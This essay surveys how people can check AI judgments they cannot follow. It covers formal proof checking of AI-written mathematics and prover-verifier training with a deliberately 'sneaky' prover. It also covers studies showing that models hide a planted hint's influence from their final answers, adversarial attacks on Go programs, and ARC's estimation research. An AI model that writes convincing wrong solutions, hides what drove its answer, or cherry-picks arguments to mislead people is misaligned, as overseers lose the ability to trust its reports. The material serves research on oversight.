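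Suppose that one complicated model in 1,000 is accurate enough, and that 5,000 simple models are scattered at random among the complicated ones. The chance that none of the simple models is accurate enough is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent. Semenova and colleagues also prove a version that, instead of random scattering, assumes that every accurate complicated model has a simple model close to it and that similar models make similar errors.

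They tested the idea on 38 data sets with five common methods, ranging from logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, to methods that combine many decision trees. To estimate the size of the Rashomon set, they sampled decision trees up to seven levels deep and counted a tree as accurate if its error was within five percentage points of the best. On the data sets with the largest shares of accurate trees, all five methods had training results within about 5 percent of one another. The models, including the simple ones, also did about as well on new data as in training.

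Even the largest of these shares was only about 1 in 10³⁹. If simple models were scattered at random, it would take an enormous number of them to make an accurate one likely, so the calculation with 5,000 models can't explain the result. Simple models must be accurate much more often than randomly chosen ones. This is plausible because a few features often contain most of the useful information, but Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their theorems' assumptions are hard to verify in practice.

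Dawes's comparison of formulas is consistent with this, because formulas with very different weights did well, including the simplest, which weighted all its inputs equally.

The 38 data sets were tables, most with about 15 to 25 features, such as a patient's test results. Semenova and colleagues warn that their method of measuring the Rashomon set may not suit images. Go also seems different from these tables, since nobody could write down good heuristics for it. A simple model may also be possible only after someone has found the right features, as the doctors did with the biopsies.

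A simple model can also be as accurate as a complicated one and still give different answers. If each is wrong in 5 percent of cases, they can disagree in as many as 10 percent. A person can consider the simple model's reasons when the two models agree, but in the other cases those reasons support the opposite answer, and the complicated model may be right.

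## Outside games, which superhuman judgments have come with something people could check?

When two models disagree about a patient, people may have to wait for a later diagnosis to learn which was right. Mathematics should be one of the easiest fields in which to check a system that is better than people, because a mathematician who doubts a new theorem can ask for the proof and check it, whoever or whatever found it. In 2026 AI systems began to produce proofs faster than mathematicians could read them, which tested that expectation.

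### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

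OpenAI also published versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean file states a theorem in exact symbols and then gives a proof. A program checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms and previously checked theorems, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. People can therefore know that a proof passed without reading it or trusting its author.

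About 42 percent of the main results in the AI-generated mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest depend on written proofs that experts have to read. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

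Three withdrawals out of 722 are weak evidence of the error rate, because experts can't have read most of the manuscripts in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs without a Lean version. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians had not confirmed the most famous claims, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science. OpenAI had consulted a panel of mathematicians about how to publish the work, but the panel had not endorsed the findings.

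In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a test made up of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, with one attempt per problem and a limit of $300 and 72 hours for each attempt. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved two problems, and four other models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000.

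All the failed attempts in the main test ran out of budget without a verified proof, so none left a plausible but false proof for an expert to catch. Anyone relying on the results has to check that the 68 formal statements are right, but only once, however many attempts the models make.

Some solutions can be checked without Lean. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page describes another set of open problems, and Epoch wrote a separate program to check proposed solutions to each one. One problem asks for a curve with a particular property. A program can test a proposed curve even if mathematicians have no idea how to find one.

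### Does the formal statement say what someone meant?

Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. If someone forgot to require positive numbers when writing it in Lean, an AI system could "disprove" the theorem with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would correctly accept the disproof, because the statement in the file is false, but that statement isn't Fermat's theorem.

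The statements in Epoch's test are short enough for a person to check for mistakes of this kind. Fifty of them come from a collection that Google maintains, and an AI system wrote the other 18. Epoch's staff reviewed those 18, but they say they are not Lean experts and are looking for specialists to review them again. Epoch also warns that Lean itself surely has bugs, though it expects them to let a false proof through only very rarely.

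A correct-looking statement can depend on unproved assumptions or empty definitions. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two early attempts to put the disproof into Lean. In one, an automated system filled gaps with placeholder structures that passed Lean's checks but proved nothing. In the other, a team finished the formal proof only by assuming the two deepest results it needed. The second proof is still useful because it shows that the disproof is right if those two results are, but a person has to read the assumptions to know that it shows only this.

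*The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) is an even clearer example. Its Lean proofs have no unproved steps, but its theorems are about sequences of numbers and functions of time. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, enter only through the theorems' assumptions. Some of these assumptions are established facts from other work. Another, which the paper calls a positive defect, is unproved, and proving it would settle an open question about the equations. The paper states this, but someone who read only that its theorems had passed Lean's checks could easily overestimate what had been proved.

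The same paper points out a limit of OpenAI's best-known result. On 8 September 2026, the company announced that its model had shown how a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time. The result covers only fluids pushed by an outside force. The question is still open for fluids without such a force, and even a perfect Lean proof of the forced case would not answer it.

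### A correct theorem with a different proof

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result as both a long written proof and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean check doesn't cover the written proof.

They explain the problem with a small example. Let

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1.

A chatbot was given a wrong proof of a true theorem, which says that *p*(*x*) is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof relied on the claim that *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which fails at *x* = 0, where the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean confirmed the theorem, but the user's proof was still wrong.

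The researchers found differences of this sort in OpenAI's work. One lemma in the written proof limits the size of a function and its first *m* derivatives by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs *m* + 5, so it is a weaker claim. Elsewhere, both a bound and how it is derived are different. Bastounis and his co-authors don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they say the Lean check gives no reason to believe it is right, so experts should review it like any other proof.

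According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen, one of the three researchers, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean version, provided its statement and assumptions are right, but those who want to learn the argument and use it elsewhere need the written proof.

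Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't settle the matter, because someone would have to check that translation too. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop, which no computer can do in every case. Like the theorems about chess on large boards, this result is about the hardest cases, so a person can still compare one short theorem with its Lean statement.

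### Proofs that people can follow

The disproof of Erdős's conjecture about unit distances shows how much longer a computer-checkable proof can be than one written for people. The written proof was 18 pages long. Epoch AI reports that a later, complete Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. At one line per second, a person would need almost 14 days to read it nonstop. Most of the extra length comes from a deep theorem that the written proof could cite but that Lean's standard library didn't contain.

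Nine mathematicians checked the written proof and published a paper about it on the same day as OpenAI's announcement. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it without hesitation for the leading journal in mathematics if a human had written it. According to Park, experts also had to discuss, simplify and improve the argument before other mathematicians could use it. This may be the best example so far of a superhuman result with a justification that people can follow, though its 18 pages are enough only for readers who already understand, or are willing to trust, a good deal of number theory.

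Few of the 722 manuscripts will get nine experts each. Infobae reports that the mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had sent them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. A Lean proof of such a result would show that it is true, even if nobody understood why.

On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, is mathematically sound. Outsiders have even less to check in this case, because OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. They want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it.

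### Formal checks on everyday tasks

Some researchers want to use formal checking outside mathematics. In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. In their example, a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel from the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March, a day too early.

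A language model turns the request into exact rules and picks out the relevant facts, such as the prices and dates. A program then checks the facts against the rules. For example, if a trip's total of $750 is within the budget but the hotel booking starts a day too early, the program rejects the trip. In tests, this method was on average 16.6 percent more accurate than having a language model judge the agent's work directly.

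"Accuracy" here means agreement with a majority vote of three leading AI models, so the figure doesn't show how often people would agree. A person also still has to check the list of rules, much as a mathematician has to check a theorem's formal statement. If the language model leaves out the user's need for a hotel near the station, the program will approve one on the wrong side of the city. "Near the station" is also easier to define exactly than "good for the user", and most of the judgments people would like help with seem closer to the second.

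### Telling men's eyes from women's

Doctors photograph the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that senses light, to look for disease. Eye specialists couldn't tell from such a photograph whether the patient was a man or a woman. *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network that could. Given randomly chosen photographs of one man and one woman, it would rate the man's as more likely to be male about 97 percent of the time.

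Anyone with the patients' records can confirm this, because the records give each patient's sex. But a doctor who knows the success rate is high still doesn't know what to look for in the next photograph.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out how men's and women's retinas differ. They trained their own network to tell them apart in photographs, then studied images that highlighted the areas important to its decisions. From these they made 14 guesses about the differences. They tested the guesses on new photographs and found significant differences for nine, five of which held up on another set. On average, men's retinas had longer blood vessels with more branches and more branching points. Vessels also covered a larger share of one quadrant of the retina, and the area around the optic nerve was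 darker.

Been Kim's experiments with scrambled networks are a good reason to distrust highlighted images as explanations. Delavari and colleagues used such images only to get ideas for features, which they then measured in other patients. The five differences are therefore real even if the network doesn't rely on them.

The researchers then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than 31 non-experts, but afterwards they did much better. Unlike the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves, they learned features described in words, and the test scored them against the patients' actual sex instead of the network's predictions.

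Still, a difference between averages can be weak evidence about one person. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve in each sex, with averages half a standard deviation apart. A doctor who used only that feature would be right about 60 percent of the time. With five such features, all independent, the doctor could be right at most about 71 percent of the time, and would need about 28 to match the network. Longer vessels probably tend to have more branches, so the five real features are unlikely to be independent. A doctor can check whether the vessels have more branches, but that difference probably accounts for only a small part of the network's confidence.

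### Training a model to write solutions people can check

In the retina study, researchers looked for reasons after the network had learned to make the judgment. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead trained a language model to give easily checked reasons when solving grade-school maths problems. Rewarding the model only for correct answers made it accurate, but its solutions looked so unlike human ones that people with limited time had trouble judging them.

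Their method uses two models. The *prover* writes a solution, and the *verifier*, a smaller model, gives it a score *v* between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be correct. The researchers tell the prover to play either a helpful or a sneaky role. It gets a reward for convincing the verifier with a correct solution in the helpful role, and with a wrong one in the sneaky role.

Let *q* be 1 if the solution suits the role and 0 if it doesn't. A simple reward that meets the researchers' conditions is

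*r* = *q*(1 + *v*).

In the helpful role, a correct solution earns 1.9 if its score for convincingness is 0.9, and 1.2 if that score is 0.2. A wrong solution earns nothing, however convincing it is. In the sneaky role, a correct solution earns nothing, and a convincing wrong one can earn 1.9.

In each round of training, the researchers first train the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from earlier rounds. They then train the prover against that verifier in both its helpful and sneaky roles, and use its new solutions to train the verifier in the next round. As the verifier gets harder to fool, the sneaky prover has to make subtler mistakes, and the helpful prover has to write solutions that are easier to tell apart from the sneaky ones.

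Ideally, the helpful prover's solutions would all be correct, and the verifier would accept all of them while rejecting every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind. The paper proves that this is possible exactly when the game has a certain stable outcome, in which the verifier commits to a way of judging and the provers respond as well as they can. The proof assumes that a prover can be any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions. Real language models don't meet that assumption, so the experiments could only aim to approximate the ideal.

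Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, even though the training had used a small model in their place. But they became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions. For example, a person who gained 10 percentage points on honest solutions and lost 20 on deceptive ones would be more accurate overall only if fewer than a third of the solutions were deceptive.

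After checkability training, the prover solved more problems than it had at the start, but fewer than a version the researchers trained only for correct answers. They call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*. Someone who insists on solutions that are easy to check may have to accept a system that is wrong more often.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the tax by splitting the work between two models. A fixed model solves the problem, and a second model, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. In the experiments, training was stable and the solutions became easier to follow without any loss of accuracy. The finding that they were easier to follow is qualitative, however, and the paper leaves careful tests with people to future work. It also suggests that another possible cause of the original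 tax is that the prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

A translator can work from a maths solution because the solution already has steps, even if they are hard to read. AlphaZero's value for a position is a single number, with no steps to translate. To justify a judgment like that, the translator would have to find its own argument, which may be as hard as solving the problem from scratch.

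### When the answer comes late or never

All this work relied on some way of getting the right answer. Epoch had a program that checks proofs, the eye researchers had patients' records, and Kirchner and colleagues had the answers to the maths problems. Kirchner and colleagues did not try training without known answers, leaving that for future work. Without such answers, a verifier might learn only which solutions people find convincing, and the provers would then learn to write those.

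Suppose an AI system forecasts a 70 percent chance that a government will fall within five years. It could list its reasons, and a person could check each fact, but could not easily check how much weight each one deserves. If the government survives, the forecast may still have been good. It takes about 100 such forecasts with known outcomes to tell whether events given a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time or only 60 percent. If each forecast takes five years to resolve, the system may be obsolete before the evidence is available.

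Strategic judgments are even harder to check, because nobody sees what the rejected option would have led to. Strong players can finish a chess game from the same position 1,000 times, but a company that closes a factory on an AI system's advice can't go back and keep it open to compare.

Choosing which questions to study is also a matter of judgment, and Lean can't check whether a question was worth asking, only whether the answer is correct. International Business Times says that the 722 manuscripts were those OpenAI considered significant enough to publish. Some mathematicians suspect that the model came up with some of the questions itself, because they doubt anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them.

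The Erdős test depends on the same kind of judgment. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the 68 from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. Epoch calls this approach highly subjective. Bloom said every mathematician would probably wonder why some of the problems were on another list he helped choose. It may take generations to see that a choice was good. The model's disproof about unit distances used a part of number theory that, as Park points out, mathematicians had developed over a century without knowing it would be used this way.

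## What can a person rely on when no short justification is found?

People who can't get a short justification for a verdict may insist on one anyway, and a capable system can usually produce something that looks like one. In *Limits to Legibility*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit warns against this, using AlphaGo as an example. A programmer could modify AlphaGo to find a few lines of play that agree with its network's evaluation and show only those. Kulveit thinks these lines might convince a person, but the person would still have only a superficial idea of why AlphaGo rated the position as it did.

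The lines a program shows to support its verdict are good evidence only if the person knows how the program picked them, as with any sample chosen to defend a verdict. If White loses in 900 of 1,000 plausible continuations and wins in the other 100, the program can still defend a verdict that White is winning by showing five of those wins.

A sound argument doesn't have this weakness. If a program finds a forced mate after its network has picked the move, the proof is still valid, because a person can check that it covers every reply. But the proof doesn't show how the network will judge the next position. Someone who has checked ten such proofs knows that ten moves were right, but has learned about the network only in positions that have short proofs.

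Demanding reasons can also make people give up good judgments. Kulveit imagines someone who feels that a certain person wouldn't benefit from a productivity system. Asked why, he mentions research he read about on Twitter, then backs down when told the studies are weak. But his feeling came from experience with about a hundred people, not from the studies. Kulveit also thinks a Go grandmaster who played only the moves he could best justify would become much weaker, a human version of the legibility tax.

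### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. That text may not be the missing justification, because a model could produce plausible reasons that had little to do with its answer, as people sometimes do.

Researchers test for this by planting a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model first answers a multiple-choice question. It then gets the same question with an added sentence saying that a Stanford professor favors a different option, which is chosen at random. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning reflects the hint's influence.

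*Lie to Me* (2026) measured how often reasoning models acknowledge hints. The overall rate was 69.7 percent when a language model classified the responses, but 82.6 percent with a method based partly on matching text patterns. For hints that invited a model to agree with someone, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement.

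Three of the models also wrote very different things in their reasoning and in their final answers.

| Model | Acknowledged the hint in its reasoning | Acknowledged the hint in its answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

Someone who read only these models' answers would almost never learn about the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. This seems right, since an account can leave out one influence and still describe the others correctly. A model may also mention a hint that didn't affect its reasoning, so searching the text for the hint can mislead either way. The paper's experiments used fairly small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

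If an answer depends on how the model weighed the evidence, a reader needs to know whether the written reasoning really led to it, and rates of 70 or 80 percent are too low to assume that it did. An influence spread over millions of training examples would also be much harder to put into words than a planted hint, even for a model that left nothing out.

Changing the question is a more direct test. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by editing the prompt to see what changes. AI agents then tried to predict the results of these experiments, and those with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than those that only read the transcript. A person who suspects that some detail swayed an answer can likewise remove it and ask again. This is easy, but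 it tests only the details someone thinks to change.

### What a track record supports

Kulveit suggests saying what experience a feeling comes from and how often such feelings have been right. In his example, the speaker could say that he has met about a hundred similar people and that his earlier feelings about them were right more than half the time. That is more honest than citing the research, but being right more than half the time may mean very little. If the productivity system fails for 60 percent of people, someone with no insight can be right 60 percent of the time by always predicting failure.

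A person can rely on a source's good track record without understanding any of its judgments, because checking the record takes only the verdicts and the outcomes. If a source has been right in all of 1,000 past cases, and new cases are like the old ones, a person can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 0.3 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the error rate is below one in a million requires collecting outcomes for about 3 million cases, with no mistakes among them.

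Go programs can fail when new cases are not like the old ones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang and colleagues, describes a program trained to beat KataGo by exploiting its mistakes. The attacking program loses to amateurs, but it gets KataGo to misjudge the safety of a ring-shaped group of stones. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs convincingly.

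KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to its training, and the new networks defended well against the original attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against this defence and two others (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). The first of those two alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness.

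| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo from 2022, with no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo from December 2023, with added positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo from May 2024, with more added positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers differ from row to row, but all used some version of the ring strategy. People find the versions much alike and about equally easy to defend against, but the programs didn't reliably apply what they had learned from one version to the next. Another attacker used a completely different trick to beat the December 2023 network in 91 percent of games, although KataGo was using only 512 simulations per move.

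The three defences made attacks harder and increased the compute they required, but none stopped a newly trained attacker. Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting a program against any one fixed attack takes fairly little compute, so training against a much wider range of attacks might eventually work. The latest KataGo network they tested was from May 2024.

KataGo's record in ordinary games is still evidence of how it will play in other ordinary games. If a dangerous ring comes up by chance once in 100,000 games, a record of 10,000 games has about a 90 percent chance of containing none, but an opponent who knows the weakness can aim for one in every game. A track record is weakest where someone else chooses the cases and benefits from mistakes. It can also be a poor guide without an opponent, if people start using a system on questions unlike those in its record.

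A much weaker player can sometimes correct a superhuman Go program. Amateurs easily learn to recognise a ring of stones, so they have reason to distrust KataGo's evaluation when they see one. This works only for weaknesses that someone has already found.

### Checking the knowledge behind the verdicts

In *imitative generalisation*, which Christiano first proposed as "learning the prior", people check the general knowledge behind many verdicts at once. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes explains it with photographs of dogs. Suppose people have labelled a set of photographs by breed, and every husky in the set is on snow. They want to label a second set, in which some huskies are on grass. A network trained on the first set might learn that a photograph with a lot of white in the lower half shows a husky, a rule that fits the first set but fails on the second.

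The method instead searches for written instructions, *z*, that a person could use to label the photographs. It looks for the *z* that maximises

log *P*(*z*) + log *P*(*y*₁ | *x*₁, *z*) + … + log *P*(*y*ₙ | *x*ₙ, *z*),

where *P*(*z*) is how plausible people find the instructions, and *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *z*) is the probability that someone who believed them would give photograph *x*ᵢ its correct label *y*ᵢ. People can't rate every candidate, so models learn to imitate their ratings and do most of this work.

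Suppose people give a 1 in 100 chance to "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf", but only 1 in a million to "a husky is a photograph with white at the bottom". If the two descriptions fit the labels equally well, the first is 10,000 times more probable. People then use it as instructions for labeling a sample of the second set, and a model that has learned to imitate those labels classifies the rest, so it never has to decide for itself how to classify a husky on grass.

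Enough data can outweigh people's sense of what is plausible. Suppose the snow rule gives each correct label a probability of 95 percent and the sensible instructions give it 90 percent. After 100 photographs, this favours the snow rule by a factor of about 220, which isn't enough to overcome the 10,000. After 200 photographs the factor is about 50,000, which is enough. The method has to allow this because people's first impressions can be wrong. For example, Go players would have given a low rating to a book that recommended shoulder hits on the fifth line.

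If the method worked, people could check the instructions once and apply them to any number of cases, as players do with the binary sum in Nim. Barnes lists several obstacles. Searching through long texts for the best one is hard. Words may also convey the knowledge poorly, since people learn dog breeds more easily from examples than from descriptions. Pictures could help with dogs, but it is much less clear what would help people understand instructions about protein folding.

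The most serious objection is that *z* may be too large to check. *Notes on Learning the Prior* gives the example of using all of Wikipedia as *z*. A person can answer one question by reading only the relevant pages, but would have to judge all of Wikipedia to say how likely it is that everything in it is true. If 1,000 independent statements are each 99 percent likely, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000. Real statements also depend on one another, so a person can't just multiply their probabilities.

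Checking statements in small groups can miss a contradiction among all of them. For example, three statements about the roll of a fair four-sided die might be that the result is 1 or 2, that it is 1 or 3, and that it is 2 or 3. Each statement has a probability of 1/2, and any two are both true with probability 1/4, but the three can't all be true. If the last statement is changed to "1 or 4", these probabilities stay the same, but all three statements are true when the die shows 1. So someone who knew the probability of every statement and every pair still couldn't tell whether the three can all be true together.

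Barnes also considers making *z* a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as a note that a particular neuron detects dogs' ears. People could then use the network without describing every pixel in words. But they would have to check the notes, since calling a snow detector a husky detector would fit the first set of photographs just as well. Christiano later wrote that *z* would probably have to reflect the structure of the original network, and Geoffrey Irving thought it likely to end up as the network's weights. In that case, people would again have to interpret a network they don't understand. Barnes has said that she and Christiano have no version in mind that seems likely to work, although she thinks the general direction is right.

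### Estimates that later arguments can revise

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for a weaker kind of argument than proof. A *heuristic argument* gives a best estimate from what people know so far, and a later argument can change it. Its main tool is to assume that two things are unrelated until someone finds a connection:

*P*(*A* and *B*) ≈ *P*(*A*) · *P*(*B*).

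The standard example is twin primes, which are pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2. Near 10,000, about one number in 9.2 is prime. If whether *x* is prime had no bearing on whether *x* + 2 is prime, both would be prime for about one *x* in 85, so a range of 100 numbers should contain about one pair. The same reasoning suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes, which nobody has proved.

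The heuristic argument for twin primes gives the same estimate for pairs of primes *x* and *x* + 1, which is badly wrong. One of the two numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair, yet the argument would have put the probability of infinitely many pairs at 1. Its probabilities don't allow for the chance that someone will find an overlooked connection. For twin primes, the known connections raise the estimate by only about 30 percent, but without a proof nobody can rule out another that would change it completely.

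Christiano and colleagues want a program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a claim and a set of arguments and returns a best estimate. They list six properties it should have. For example, repeating an argument or adding an irrelevant one shouldn't change the estimate. They know of no estimator with all six. One simple candidate takes the midpoint between the lowest and highest values that anyone has proved possible. If nobody can prove anything about two yes-or-no facts, it assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of the four combinations, so the probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1.

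They also expect that valid arguments will sometimes make an estimate worse. This could let a system mislead people by choosing which valid arguments to submit, much as AlphaGo could by choosing which lines of play to show.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano now heads, wants to use such estimates to predict how AI systems will behave. Suppose a system causes a disaster only if three independent conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) notes that it would take about 10¹⁸ random trials to see this happen. Someone who knew how the system worked could estimate the probability of each condition separately, using about 3 million trials in total, and multiply the results. This would avoid the main drawback of relying on a track record, which is having to wait for rare failures to occur.

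An algorithm would use the explanation to calculate such an estimate. ARC expects that the explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, so people wouldn't read it. They would have to check the algorithm and decide what counts as a disaster. ARC hopes that finding the explanation would take no more computation than training the network, which would roughly double the total.

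AlphaZero shows why a short description of a system isn't enough to explain its judgments. An ARC researcher notes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that a short program and a random seed, the starting point for the program's random choices, determine everything about AlphaZero. The program only needs to contain the rules of the games and the training method. But to get a verdict on a position from that description, someone would have to repeat the training, and would get the same unexplained number. The researcher suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run.

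So far the method works on much simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of networks with random weights by calculating how each layer changes the distribution of its inputs. For the same amount of computation, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 on networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 on networks with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method did especially well on rare events, estimating probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 to within 30 percent with about as much computation as 5,700 random trials.

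These networks were untrained, and there is still no comparable method for trained ones. Wu and colleagues nevertheless offer what they call a bold conjecture, that someone who knew how two chess networks were trained could estimate how often one would beat the other without having them play. The estimate would have to be at least as accurate as one made by playing games with the same amount of computation.

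Even a good estimate of how often a network wins wouldn't show whether it is right about a particular position. To get closer to this, ARC has proposed finding out why a network usually does well, then flagging any case where it seems to do well for a different reason. Such a flag might warn a Go player to trust KataGo's evaluation of a ring-shaped group less than usual. But nobody has yet defined this idea exactly in mathematical terms, and ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

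In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the programme as two bets. He thinks it very likely that there is a good explanation for everything a network does, but less likely than not that finding these explanations is practical. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.
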